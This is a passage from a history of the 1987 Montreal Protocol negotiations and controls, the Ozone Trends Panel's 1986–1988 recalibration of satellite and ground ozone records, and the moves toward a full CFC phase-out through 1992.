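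Several members of President Reagan's cabinet also thought the American position was too strict. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the dispute was still going on in February 1987, when Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, supported by the budget office and the Commerce and Agriculture departments, led the opposition to a second cut of 30%, which would bring the total to 50%. The State Department and the EPA replied that a treaty with only a 20% cut might be worse than none, because it would give governments a false sense of having done enough.

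In a White House memo of 12 May, *Stratospheric Ozone Status*, Bledsoe (1987) reported that agencies held "somewhat differing positions". Four weeks later, in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick (1987), told the Deputy Secretary of State that a cabinet-level meeting on 20 May had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions".

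The Council of Economic Advisers, at first sceptical, came to support a strong treaty. In May it compared the costs of controls with the deaths from skin cancer they would prevent. It estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. The benefits of the first two steps were about 100 times their costs, and the council thought the further cut also appeared justified.

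About 93% of the deaths avoided came from the freeze and the first cut, because most of the forecast damage came from growth. These numbers depended on forecasts far into the future, so they were imprecise. But with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 100 to 1, the economists could have overestimated the benefits tenfold without changing their conclusion about the first two steps.

Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that morning, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Benedick later credited Secretary of State George Shultz, who had warned that a reversal would damage American credibility abroad. The Archive thinks the economists' study must also have played a major role. There was also a legal reason to want a treaty, because if the talks failed, the courts would probably compel the EPA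 to impose cuts on American companies alone. Bills in Congress for national controls added to this pressure. Haas reports that when Senator John Chafee asked Benedick at a hearing in May whether his bills were helping the negotiations, Benedick said they were.

Another dispute in the final week was over how many countries had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Spraying Doom on a Good Effort* (1987) criticised the Reagan administration for a surprise demand that threatened the agreement. The existing draft would have let countries with 40% of world CFC production block the treaty. The White House had already been pressing its negotiators to secure wider participation.

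### The controls agreed in Montreal

Fifty-five states and the European Economic Community took part in the three-day conference, and twenty-four nations signed the protocol on 16 September. The official text, UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), covers five CFCs (CFC-11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons, which contain bromine.

The Protocol does not set a separate limit for each chemical. It gives each one an ozone-depleting potential, its estimated effect on ozone per kilogram compared with CFC-11. A country multiplies the amount of each chemical by this number and adds up the results:

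calculated level = sum of (amount × ozone-depleting potential)

CFC-12 has an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0 and CFC-113 has one of 0.8. A country using 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 therefore has a calculated level of 100 + 40 = 140. To halve this to 70, it could stop using CFC-113 and keep 70 tonnes of CFC-12, or choose any other mix with the same total. This let countries begin with whatever was cheapest to replace. CFCs and halons have separate totals, so a country cannot offset higher use of one group by cutting the other.

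The limits apply to production and to consumption, which the Protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. Both are measured against 1986. The negotiators chose a year that had already ended so that no country could raise its allowance by making more during the talks. If the treaty took effect on schedule, the limits would be:

- **From July 1989:** CFCs no higher than in 1986.
- **From 1992:** halons no higher than in 1986.
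- **From July 1993:** CFCs at most 80% of the 1986 level.
- **From July 1998:** CFCs at most 50% of the 1986 level.

Countries could exceed their production limits by 10% of their 1986 level, rising to 15% at the last step, to supply developing countries or to move production to more efficient plants. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year could delay their own controls by ten years. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, parties had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

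The Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore delay it by not ratifying. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force, which required 20 ratifications, and by December 1987 it had 14.

A 50% cut would not stop chlorine from building up in the air. In 1986 EPA officials were saying that stopping it would take an immediate 85% cut. If they were right, natural processes were removing only 15% as much chlorine as emissions added, and the other 85% was accumulating. Halving emissions at once would still leave 50 − 15 = 35% of the original emissions accumulating each year, about two-fifths of the earlier rate, and the treaty's actual cuts were to take more than ten years. The treaty made sense as a way to prevent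 the large losses in the EPA's table, but it was clearly too weak if CFCs were already destroying ozone over Antarctica every spring.

### How the parties could revise the controls

The parties already had a more ambitious goal than a 50% cut. They declared in the preamble that their "ultimate objective" was to eliminate ozone-depleting substances as scientific knowledge developed, taking account of technical and economic considerations. Articles 2 and 6 let them do this without negotiating a new treaty.

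Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels to report to them at least a year before each reassessment, so the first reports were due in 1989, before even the 20% cut took effect. Governments, which for much of the previous decade had been able to choose among competing national reports, now had to obtain a common one by a fixed date and then consider whether to change the law.

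Article 2, paragraph 9, allows the parties to adjust the ozone-depleting potentials or the limits for chemicals that the Protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, provided that this majority represents at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The second condition protects large users from being outvoted by many small ones. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

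Adding a chemical is harder. Paragraph 10 lets the parties extend the list by a two-thirds vote, but they must use the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Ratification can take years. The parties could quickly raise the cut in CFC-11 from 50% to 100%, but they needed an amendment to control carbon tetrachloride, for example. The original treaty left it out, although it destroys about as much ozone per kilogram as CFC-11.

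The voting rules made the last planned cut hard to undo. It would take effect automatically in 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. For an adjustment, the consumption threshold was only half. Governments that doubted the 50% cut could accept it in 1987 and hope later evidence would show it was unnecessary, but they would have to persuade most of the others to block or change it.

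The parties adopted their first adjustments in 1990 and more in 1992, as the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records.

### Whether the ozone hole led to the treaty

Popular histories often describe the Protocol as a response to the hole. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, for instance, says that efforts to regulate CFC production internationally "gained little traction" until scientists discovered the hole. *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a teaching case by Goodman and Bogart, says that the Reagan administration stepped up its discussions because of the discovery.

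The dates only partly support this account. UNEP had been running negotiations on the ozone layer since 1982, and the lawsuit that put pressure on the EPA dated from 1984. The delegates who signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 already anticipated a protocol on CFCs, and on 23 May, a week after Farman's paper appeared, UNEP's governing council decided to convene a conference on it. But the earlier talks had produced no controls, and serious bargaining began only after the hole was known. The growth in CFC production, which became clear in the same years, could explain that timing equally well.

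The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left the ozone hole out of its risk assessment. In its notice of 14 December 1987, the agency wrote that it had "de facto assumed that the ozone hole is not related to CFCs and halons". By then the aircraft results had been public for more than two months. The agency acknowledged that the evidence from the first expedition strongly suggested a role for chlorine. But scientists had not yet established the exact reactions or the part played by the weather, and they did not know whether similar losses could occur elsewhere or affect ozone worldwide. Until these questions were answered, the agency saw no adequate basis for including the hole.

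It treated signs of a global loss in the same way. Ground stations and the Nimbus-7 satellite seemed to show that total ozone had fallen by 3–5% in about six years, while the models implied a loss of less than 1% since CFCs came into use. The EPA chose to wait for the data review that NASA and others had begun. In *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, John Hoffman, who worked on the issue at the EPA, and Wells confirm that neither the negotiators nor the rule-makers took these preliminary findings into account.

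Leaving the hole out had an advantage, because in 1986 and most of 1987 nobody could rule out that rising air or solar activity had caused it. If governments had based the treaty on the hole and the expeditions had then found a natural cause, opponents could have attacked the whole agreement. The case based on growing emissions would have survived that finding.

But the EPA's assumption gave no weight to an explanation that the agency itself considered likely, so its risk assessment understated the danger. The agency could not calculate what the hole meant for the rest of the world, but it could have said that this omission probably made its forecast too low. It did ask for public comments on the decision and promised to revise its assessment if new evidence justified it.

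Other American officials were already using the hole to persuade foreign governments. After the EPA announced its proposed rules on 1 December, the State Department instructed US diplomats, in *Cable State 382907*, to make sure host governments knew about "the recent Antarctic findings". The cable came too late to influence the Protocol, but it shows that the government used the finding in diplomacy while excluding it from its calculations.

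Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this kind of influence was also important before Montreal. They write that the hole "was a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". It frightened people more than a slow decline in ozone could. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. This public alarm made national regulation seem more likely, which gave DuPont a reason to prefer a treaty.

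It is plausible that the hole influenced the negotiations, but this is hard to prove. Thomas's agency had other reasons to act, since it was forecasting growing emissions and had a lawsuit to settle. In the Archive's account of the Washington dispute, Shultz and the economists based their arguments on skin cancer, costs and American credibility, not on Antarctica. The hole could still have made officials more willing to accept those arguments, and memos would not necessarily record this. The size of the cut is better evidence, because a 50% reduction by 1998 would have been a strange response if negotiators had believed that CFCs were already causing such severe losses. The hole probably helped to bring governments into the negotiations and keep them there, but had little effect on the size of the cuts they agreed.

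Haas instead credits an "epistemic community", a network of scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and wanted controls. In his view they influenced both the timing and the strictness of the treaty, mainly by persuading the US government and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the situation for everyone else. The work of Steed and McFarland inside DuPont fits this explanation well. But scientists had been warning about CFCs since 1974, so their influence does not by itself explain why the company listened in 1986. Karen Litfin, a political scientist whom Pielke quotes, points to substitutes, because many people believed that "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation".

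Pielke uses the case to argue that policy came before scientific consensus, citing the Academy's falling forecasts and the EPA's assumption about the hole. He is right that governments did not wait for proof of damage, as Benedick also wrote in "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster" (*Washington Post*, January 1988). But Pielke overlooks that by 1986 experts largely agreed that continued rapid growth in CFC use would seriously deplete the ozone layer. The international assessment, the EPA's study and DuPont's own scientists all found this using gas-phase models. The Protocol responded to that forecast while scientists were still debating the cause of the Antarctic hole.

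## How the Ozone Trends Panel reanalysed the measurements, 1986–1988

The Ozone Trends Panel carried out the data review that the EPA had chosen to wait for. NASA set up the panel in October 1986 with NOAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, WMO and UNEP, and its members announced their conclusions in March 1988. They found that the loss over Antarctica was real and that human-made chlorine was the main cause. They rejected a claim that satellites had detected a rapid global loss, because it depended on a poor correction for a metal plate that had darkened in orbit. They also found a smaller loss over the northern middle latitudes in the corrected versions of old ground records, and in winter this loss was about three times as large as models predicted.

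### Two alarming claims

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the panel's report, Watson, Albritton and colleagues trace the panel's origin to two claims made in 1985. Farman's team reported the Antarctic loss. Donald Heath, the NASA scientist in charge of the SBUV instrument, claimed from satellite data that total ozone had fallen worldwide by about 1% a year since 1979, and ozone near 50 km altitude by about 3% a year. Ground stations also showed a global decrease, but a smaller one.

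Scientists had expected total ozone to fall by roughly 1% a decade, and Heath's figure was about ten times that. Before 1985 most of them would probably have blamed the instrument. But the models behind that expectation had also failed to predict the ozone hole, so disagreement with them was no longer a good reason to dismiss a measurement. Similar results were still appearing as the panel finished its work. *Global Trends in Total Ozone*, published in *Science* in 1988, used TOMS data from 1979 to 1986 and reported losses over the whole globe of about twice the estimated uncertainty.

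The panel went back to nearly all the ground and satellite records, checked the instruments, and recalculated the trends. Most earlier assessors had reviewed the published literature, but that would have been of little use here because the published papers disagreed about what the instruments had measured.

### Who did the work

Robert Watson of NASA chaired the panel, and Richard Stolarski, one of the chemists who had proposed the chlorine cycle in 1974, was vice-chair. More than 100 scientists took part. Ten working groups each wrote a chapter on a subject such as satellite calibration, total ozone, stratospheric temperature or Antarctica, and an eleventh wrote an appendix on statistics. Between December 1986 and January 1988 the panel and its groups held more than 30 meetings.

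The list of contributors accompanying that appendix, *Statistical Approaches to Ozone Trend Detection* by Bloomfield, Brillinger and colleagues, names 20 panel members besides the executive secretary. Fifteen worked in the United States, six of them for NASA, and the other five came from Canada, West Germany, Australia, Norway and Britain. The panel rejected the trends in NASA's archive, even though NASA was leading the review of its own satellite's data, which might have made the panel reluctant to criticise them.

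Mack McFarland of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was a full member of the panel. He was one of the two scientists whose study had helped to change the company's position on CFCs in 1986. He also belonged to the working group on total ozone. Its chairman was Sherwood Rowland, the chemist who had first identified CFCs as a threat, and the two men examined the same station records. The World Meteorological Organization's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988) acknowledges help with publication from the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study, a research programme that CFC producers funded.

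Heath was not in any of the working groups, but Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on data from the same satellite, were. Authors and reviewers were less strictly separated, as five of the 13 listed reviewers are also listed as chapter authors.

### The plate that darkened in orbit

SBUV and TOMS measured the Earth's albedo, the fraction of the sun's ultraviolet light that it sends back to space. Ozone absorbs this light, so a higher albedo means less ozone. Each instrument found the albedo by dividing a reading of the Earth by a reading of the sun. If the instrument lost sensitivity, both readings would fall by the same fraction and their ratio would still be right. Gille, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Spacecraft Instrument Calibration and Stability* that scientists had therefore expected the method to be very stable.

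The sun is much brighter than the Earth, however. For the solar reading, a motor moved a roughened aluminium plate, the diffuser, into position to scatter sunlight into the instrument. The Earth reading did not use this plate. In simplified notation, the readings were

solar reading = F × D × S

Earth reading = I × S

F is the true sunlight and I the true light from the Earth. S is the sensitivity of the spectrometer and D the reflectivity of the plate, both relative to their values at launch. The albedo is I/F, so

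albedo = (Earth reading ÷ solar reading) × D

S has cancelled out, but D has not, so the analyst has to estimate it. Suppose the plate has lost 10% of its reflectivity but the analyst thinks it has lost 7%. The analyst then multiplies by 0.93 instead of 0.90, which makes the albedo 3.3% too high and produces a false ozone loss.

Plates in orbit darken because spacecraft materials give off vapours that settle on them, and ultraviolet light turns the deposits into a lasting film. The plate on the earlier Nimbus-4 satellite faced space all the time and dulled quickly. On Nimbus-7, the engineers kept the plate inside the instrument and usually exposed it for only about four minutes a day, but they provided no way to measure its reflectivity in orbit. Gille's working group found no explicit plan for keeping the record stable over many years, only an apparent belief that the plate would darken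 too slowly to matter.

After eight years the solar readings at the shortest wavelengths had dropped by about half. They fell fastest in four periods when the operators used the plate on every orbit, so sunlight clearly caused some of the damage. But the solar readings gave only the product D × S. Cebula, Park and Heath proposed a formula for dividing it:

D × S = e^(−rE) × e^(−st)

E is the number of hours the plate had spent in sunlight, t is the time in orbit, and r and s are constants for each wavelength. They attributed the first factor to the plate, because only the plate faced the full sun, and the second to the spectrometer. NASA's processing team adopted this formula. It gave a 27% loss of reflectivity over seven years for one important wavelength, with a formal error of only half a percentage point.

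Gille and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that the real error was much larger than the formal error of about 2%. The four periods of frequent use produced values of r that varied by 6–13%, depending on wavelength. NASA used the 1980–81 values throughout, although they fitted worst in 1984–86, when the supposed ozone loss was greatest. TOMS used the same plate as SBUV, yet its data gave values of r typically 13% higher. The group also saw little justification for assuming that all the decay with age was in the spectrometer.

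Two scientists, Herman and Hudson, then found that a nearly linear formula matched the solar readings more closely. This is not surprising, because it had more adjustable constants. The more important result was that they could divide the same decay between the plate and the spectrometer in several ways, with very different consequences for ozone near 50 km:

| Division of the decay | Ozone change near 50 km, 1978–1987 |
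|---|---|
| NASA's formula | loss of about 20% |
| Much more of it on the plate | no loss |
| Somewhat more of it on the plate | loss of about 5% |
| Less of it on the plate | slightly larger loss than NASA's |

The solar readings could not show which division was right. At 340 nanometres, where ozone absorbs almost nothing, it was reasonable to assume that the albedo of the tropics had stayed the same, so the Earth readings gave S directly. The result agreed with NASA's formula, but the other divisions gave almost the same answer at that wavelength, so the agreement was only weak evidence for the formula. This check did not work at shorter wavelengths, because assuming a constant albedo there would mean assuming that ozone had not changed.

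Temperature provided separate evidence, because ozone warms the upper stratosphere and a large loss should have cooled it considerably. Watson and colleagues report that the air between 45 and 55 km had cooled by about 1.7°C since 1979, which fits an ozone loss of less than 10%. Much of this analysis came from Stephen Fels of NOAA, who died before the full report appeared. His colleague Jerry Mahlman wrote in the report's dedication that the conclusions would have been "far less robust" without Fels's work.

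A newer satellite instrument, SBUV-2, might have helped settle the question, but its lamp system for checking the plate did not work well enough to be useful. NOAA had also not processed the data in a form that the group could compare with SBUV data.

### Repairing the ground records

The panel needed a reliable standard for judging the satellite data, and only the Dobson network had long enough records. But the network's published data also had serious faults. Rowland, Angell and colleagues explain in *Trends in Total Column Ozone Measurements* how these arose. After a recalibration, a station normally began using the new calibration at once but did not correct its old figures. The instrument had probably been drifting for years, so the record would show a gradual false trend followed by a sudden jump.

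The published record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, for example, has a sharp break in 1976–77. WMO had repeatedly asked stations to correct their old data, but hardly any had the money or staff. International rules did not allow the data centre in Canada that published the readings to correct them itself. Until 1973, stations calibrated their instruments independently and at irregular times, and some used only the manufacturer's original settings. Such instruments could be wrong by as much as 10%.

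Rumen Bojkov, a panel member from the Canadian weather service, revised the records station by station, using what was known about past calibrations. Going through every daily reading would have taken too long, so he corrected the monthly averages, and the panel called the results "provisionally revised". Rowland's group also looked for unreported recalibrations by comparing each station's readings with those of neighbouring stations, with satellite readings taken overhead, and with temperatures in the lower stratosphere, which tend to rise and fall with ozone.

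The group could check the stations against TOMS and then correct TOMS with the stations without circular reasoning, because the two kinds of error look different. A recalibration makes one station's readings jump relative to the satellite's, while darkening of the satellite's diffuser plate makes its readings drift slowly relative to those of all the stations. The group allowed for that common drift when it searched for jumps. This check would not have detected a slow error shared by the whole network.

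One instrument, Dobson No. 83, was the main safeguard against an error shared across stations. It was the American standard from 1962, and WMO made it the world standard in 1980. From the mid-1970s technicians compared more and more station instruments with it, either directly or through regional standards. Observers recalibrated No. 83 every few years at Mauna Loa, using Langley plots made under clear skies. Rowland and colleagues concluded that its calibration had stayed constant to within about 0.5% between 1972 and 1987.

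They estimated that instrument errors could produce a false trend of about 1.2% a decade at a good station with a revised record, and 3.8% at the worst. Over the 17 years the panel studied, the first figure adds up to about 2%, as large as the loss the panel was looking for. No single station could therefore establish the northern trend, so the panel had to combine many stations to partly cancel the errors specific to each station.

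### Separating a trend from natural changes

Ozone also varies naturally. It changes with the seasons, with the 11-year solar cycle, and with the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds high above the equator change direction and then change back over roughly 26 to 28 months. The panel's statisticians estimated all these effects together. In words, their model was

ozone = normal level for the month + trend for the month × years since 1970 + solar effect + wind effect + remaining variation

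The trend term was zero before 1970, so data from 1965 onwards helped establish the normal level. Each calendar month had its own trend, so January's could be steep while July's was nearly flat.

The remaining variation needed care as well, because a month with unusually high ozone often follows another one. Neighbouring months therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If φ is the correlation between one month and the next, a simple line-fitting calculation makes the error too small by a factor of about

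√[(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)]

For SBUV data averaged over most of the globe, φ was about 0.84, which gives a factor of 3.4. Heath had used simple line-fitting for the trends he published in 1986, so Bloomfield and colleagues describe the accuracy of those trends as unknown.

A short ozone record can be misleading. At Arosa in Switzerland, ozone rose by about 1.8 DU a year between 1943 and 1952 and fell by about 1.9 DU a year between 1958 and 1967. Each change was about 5% in ten years. A global average varies less than measurements from a single station, but the claim based on satellite data covered only about seven years.

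Allowing a separate trend for each month changed the result more than the statisticians had expected. The most thorough earlier analysis, by Reinsel, Tiao and their colleagues, fitted one trend for the whole year to data from 36 Dobson stations. It gave a change of −0.026 ± 0.092% a year for 1970–1984, which is no detectable loss.

Part of the difference is geographical, since their network included stations in India, Australia and South America. Their method probably mattered too, because it gave less weight to the more variable months, and ozone varies most in winter. As a hypothetical example, if ozone fell by 4% in winter and 1% in summer, and summer got four times the weight, the combined loss would be (4 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.6%, compared with a plain average of 2.5%. Farman's preference for autumn data had carried a similar risk over Antarctica.

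Calculating twelve monthly trends instead of one makes it more likely that at least one will look impressive by chance. The twelve are also not independent, because neighbouring months are correlated. But the panel had a good reason to treat winter separately, since the models also predicted more loss in winter than in summer. The panel reported the average for the whole year as well, and it showed a loss.

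### What the panel concluded

Between 30° and 64° north, total ozone fell by 1.7–3.0% from 1969 to 1986, after correcting for the solar cycle and the equatorial winds. In winter (December to March), the loss was 2.3–6.2%. These ranges show differences between latitudes, not margins of error. For roughly the same region, most models gave losses of 0.8–2.0% in winter and 0.5–1.0% in summer. The measured winter loss was about three times the modelled loss at both ends of the range.

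Watson and colleagues were careful about the cause. They called the models "broadly consistent" with the measurements except in winter, and wrote that CFCs and other trace gases might explain the northern loss "wholly, or in part". Their caution was fair, because nobody had yet flown through the northern stratosphere in winter long enough to connect chlorine with ozone loss there, as the Punta Arenas flights had done in the south.

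To check the satellite claim, the panel matched the SBUV and TOMS data to Dobson readings taken at nearly the same time and place. A loss of 1% a year would have totalled about 7% from late 1978 to late 1985, but the matched data showed a loss of only 2–3% between 53° south and 53° north. Solar activity also fell from near its maximum to near its minimum over this period, and models predicted that this alone would reduce ozone by 0.7–2%. Subtracting the solar effect leaves a loss of 0–2.3% for CFCs and all other causes.

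The panel concluded that Heath's trends were too large because of "unjustified and incorrect assumptions" about the plate. The same applied to the trends in ozone near 50 km. The panel found a loss at about 40 km, where the 1974 theory predicted the greatest loss. SAGE, a pair of satellite instruments that observed the sun through the edge of the atmosphere at sunrise and sunset, showed a decrease of 3% since 1979. Dobson readings taken with the sun near the horizon, which contain information about height, showed a decrease of 9%. The two results agree within their errors, and models predicted a decrease of 5–12% for 1979–1985.

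The evidence for the Antarctic loss was much stronger. Total ozone had dropped by more than half in spring, and in the spring of 1987 it was lower everywhere south of 60° than at any time in 30 years of measurements. A drift of a few per cent in a satellite's readings could not produce a loss of this size, and balloons and ground stations had measured it too. The panel wrote that the "weight of evidence strongly indicates" that human-made chlorine was primarily responsible. Much of that evidence came from the 1987 flights, which took place while the panel was at work. The panel wrote more cautiously that ozone south of 60° "appears" to have decreased by at least 5% throughout the year since 1979, a smaller change that was more sensitive to calibration errors.

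### Weak points and later checks

The panel released a summary on 15 March 1988. NASA published longer summaries of the chapters that August, but the full report was prepared in October 1989, according to the calendar printed with Bloomfield and colleagues' appendix. For about a year and a half, outsiders had the conclusions without the complete evidence, and could not easily check the corrections to each station, on which the northern result depended. Peer reviewers had met with the panel in January 1988, which offers some reassurance. Watson and colleagues justify such assessments by the need to inform policy in good time when important new results appear. That is a reasonable case for an early summary, but the panel could have released the revised station data with it.

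Coverage was another weakness, because 27 of the 31 Dobson stations with revised records long enough for trend analysis were in the Northern Hemisphere. Even Halley was on a separate list of stations then unsuitable for this kind of statistical analysis. The panel admitted that Dobson data could not establish trends in the tropics or in the Southern Hemisphere outside Antarctica. The corrected satellite data covered those regions, but the panel had matched that data to northern stations.

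The Panel's northern result also depended on the standard instrument, No. 83. An error in that instrument could spread to the stations and from them to the satellite data, so the two would agree even if both were wrong. The instrument was measured to be stable to about 0.5%, so such an error is unlikely to explain a winter loss of up to 6.2%. That stability gives less assurance about the smallest annual loss, 1.7%, especially since most stations had no link to the standard in the first years of the record.

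*Long-term changes in the total ozone mapping spectrometer* compared the TOMS readings with those of No. 83 at Mauna Loa. The satellite's readings were stable against No. 83 from 1979 until about 1983, but were 3% too low by 1986 and almost 7% too low by 1989. Comparison with a group of 39 Dobson stations showed a similar pattern up to 1987. A drift of 3% doesn't quite explain why the reported loss shrank from 7% to 2–3%, so the rounded claim of 1% a year probably somewhat overstated even the loss in the uncorrected data.

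In *Global Trends*, part of the international assessment of 1989, Chanin, Ehhalt and colleagues agreed with the panel that NASA's formula had almost certainly underestimated the darkening of the plate. They also pointed out that TOMS data matched to Dobson stations provide "no independent information" about the trend. The matched data could show where ozone was changing but could not confirm by how much.

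Chanin's group described how Bhartia and others had got around this problem by calculating ozone from two closely spaced SBUV wavelengths, 305.8 and 312.5 nanometres. The plate darkens by nearly the same amount at both, so comparing them largely cancels its effect. Other satellites were not an easy solution, because their instruments had calibration problems too. Chandra, McPeters and colleagues compared SBUV and TOMS with the SBUV-2 instrument for 1985–1988 and found calibration changes in all three. The plate was a likely cause for the two older instruments, while SBUV-2's calibration changed because its satellite's orbit was drifting to a later time of day.

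By 1991 NASA had reprocessed the whole TOMS record with a better correction for the plate that made no use of ground stations. The estimated drift from the start of the record to the end of 1989 was now within 1.3%. Stolarski, Bishop and colleagues, in *Ozone and Temperature Trends*, could therefore compare two independent sets of measurements. They give these changes in total ozone in per cent per decade, with 95% confidence limits:

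| Months | Ground stations, 26–64°N, 1970–1991 | Ground stations, 26–64°N, 1979–1991 | TOMS, 45°N, 1979–1991 | TOMS, 45°S, 1979–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December–March | −2.7 ± 0.7 | −4.7 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 3.5 | −5.2 ± 1.5 |
| May–August | −1.3 ± 0.4 | −3.3 ± 1.2 | −2.9 ± 2.1 | −6.2 ± 3.0 |
| September–November | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 1.6 | −1.7 ± 1.9 | −4.4 ± 3.2 |

The northern figures from TOMS and the ground stations agree well, and both show the greatest loss in winter. The panel's winter loss of 2.3–6.2% over 17 years is 1.4–3.6% a decade, and the ground figure for 1970–1991 falls in the middle of that range. This agreement is good evidence that neither No. 83 nor the choice of statistical model created the northern trend, although the wide limits on the TOMS figures make the check less exact than it looks. Stolarski and colleagues write that the losses of the 1980s were significant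 in every season, but in their table the autumn ranges for the northern middle latitudes include zero.

Data from Soviet stations gave further support. The panel had found the stations' older filter instruments unreliable because they read 20–30% too high when the sun was low. For the 1991 assessment, scientists checked the calibration records of 29 of these stations and excluded data from before 1973.

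The biggest change was in the south. The panel had been unable to give a trend there from ground data, but TOMS showed losses at 45° south at least as large as those at 45° north in most seasons. There was no significant loss in the tropics. Heath's rate of 1% a year was still too high as a global average. But *Global Trends in Total Ozone* had been right, for the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, that ozone was also falling outside the Antarctic spring, even though its data had a faulty calibration.

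## From the panel's findings to a full phase-out, 1988–1992

Nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings, the world's largest CFC producer called for an end to the chemicals. Governments agreed in London in June 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the end of 1995. The panel almost certainly prompted the company's decision. Its influence on the governments' decisions is harder to measure, because substitutes, American law and an offer of money to developing countries also encouraged a phase-out.

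### DuPont's reversal in March 1988

Pressure to strengthen the Protocol began before the panel reported. According to the NJIT chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, American lawmakers called for new negotiations in November 1987, a few weeks after scientists released the first results of the Punta Arenas flights. On 22 February 1988 Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger challenged DuPont to keep its mid-1970s promise to stop making CFCs if they proved a threat to health.

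DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The panel released its summary on 15 March. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again and announced "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of CFCs. He described the panel's report as "important new information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

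A longer Los Angeles Times article, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, gives the company's reasoning. DuPont had calculated that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal controls, even if the controls took full effect in five years instead of ten. It set no date for ending production, but hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. Joseph Glas, the head of its CFC business, gave a date in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, committing the company to a phase-out by the turn of the century. He also urged governments to start the Protocol's assessment process immediately.

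In April 1988, American makers of foam food containers promised to stop using CFCs by the end of the year. The EPA issued its final rules in August, but they only put the existing treaty into effect, with its 50% cut. In September the agency's head, Lee Thomas, said for the first time that the United States and other countries must phase out the chemicals completely. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that he based this on the panel's finding that ground instruments showed more ozone loss than models had predicted.

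### The assessment panels of 1989

In October 1988 government experts met in The Hague and set up the panels that the Protocol required before its first review. They did this before the treaty was even in force. The parties approved the arrangement in Helsinki in May 1989, and the panels had finished their work by that autumn. UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) describes who took part and what they found:

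| Panel | People | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 136 authors and reviewers from 25 countries | human-made chlorine and bromine are the main cause of the ozone hole |
| Environmental effects | 48 authors and reviewers from 17 countries | each 1% loss of ozone means about 3% more non-melanoma skin cancer and 0.6% more cataracts |
| Technology | 110 authors from 22 countries | use of the five controlled CFCs could fall by at least 95% by 2000 |
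| Economics | 24 authors from 12 countries | the benefits of protecting the ozone layer are much greater than the costs |

Robert Watson, who had led the Ozone Trends Panel, chaired the science panel with Dan Albritton. The review of their report was not fully independent, because at least 29 scientists both prepared the report and reviewed it. Eighty-seven prepared it and 78 reviewed it, but only 136 took part in all.

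The technology panel gave governments an international estimate of how fast each industry could change, which they had not had in Montreal. It counted a cut as feasible if substitutes or new processes could replace the chemical without much harm to the product's quality, performance and reliability. Foam makers, for example, could virtually stop using CFCs by 1995, while old car air conditioners would still need them after 2000. The report recorded that the experts disagreed about halons. Most thought a complete phase-out possible by 2005, but some considered any schedule premature until someone found a substitute.

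The economists' finding is weaker than it looks. They wrote that the benefits were "undoubtedly much greater" than the costs, but also that putting a money value on the benefits was difficult, if not impossible. This hardly matters for the first half of the cuts, which would cost little or nothing overall. But the cost estimates for the rest "vary widely", so the panel's confidence must have come mostly from the scale of the possible harm. Two of its three chairs, Stephen Andersen and John Hoffman, also worked for the EPA, whose head had already called for a phase-out.

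A working group of governments combined the four reports into the synthesis, using UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989). The July version listed five ways of controlling the chemicals under the heading "Options". The November version presented the same five cases in an appendix as "example scenarios", noted that they did not come directly from the panels' reports, and added that other controls might also stabilise chlorine. These changes left the chlorine figures as they were but made it clearer that the experts were describing consequences and leaving the choice to governments.

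### Chlorine loading

The five cases compare policies by their chlorine loading, the total amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, most of it from human-made chemicals, measured in parts per billion (ppb). Calculating it requires no ozone chemistry. For each gas, the sum runs year by year:

chlorine next year = chlorine this year + chlorine emitted − (chlorine this year ÷ lifetime)

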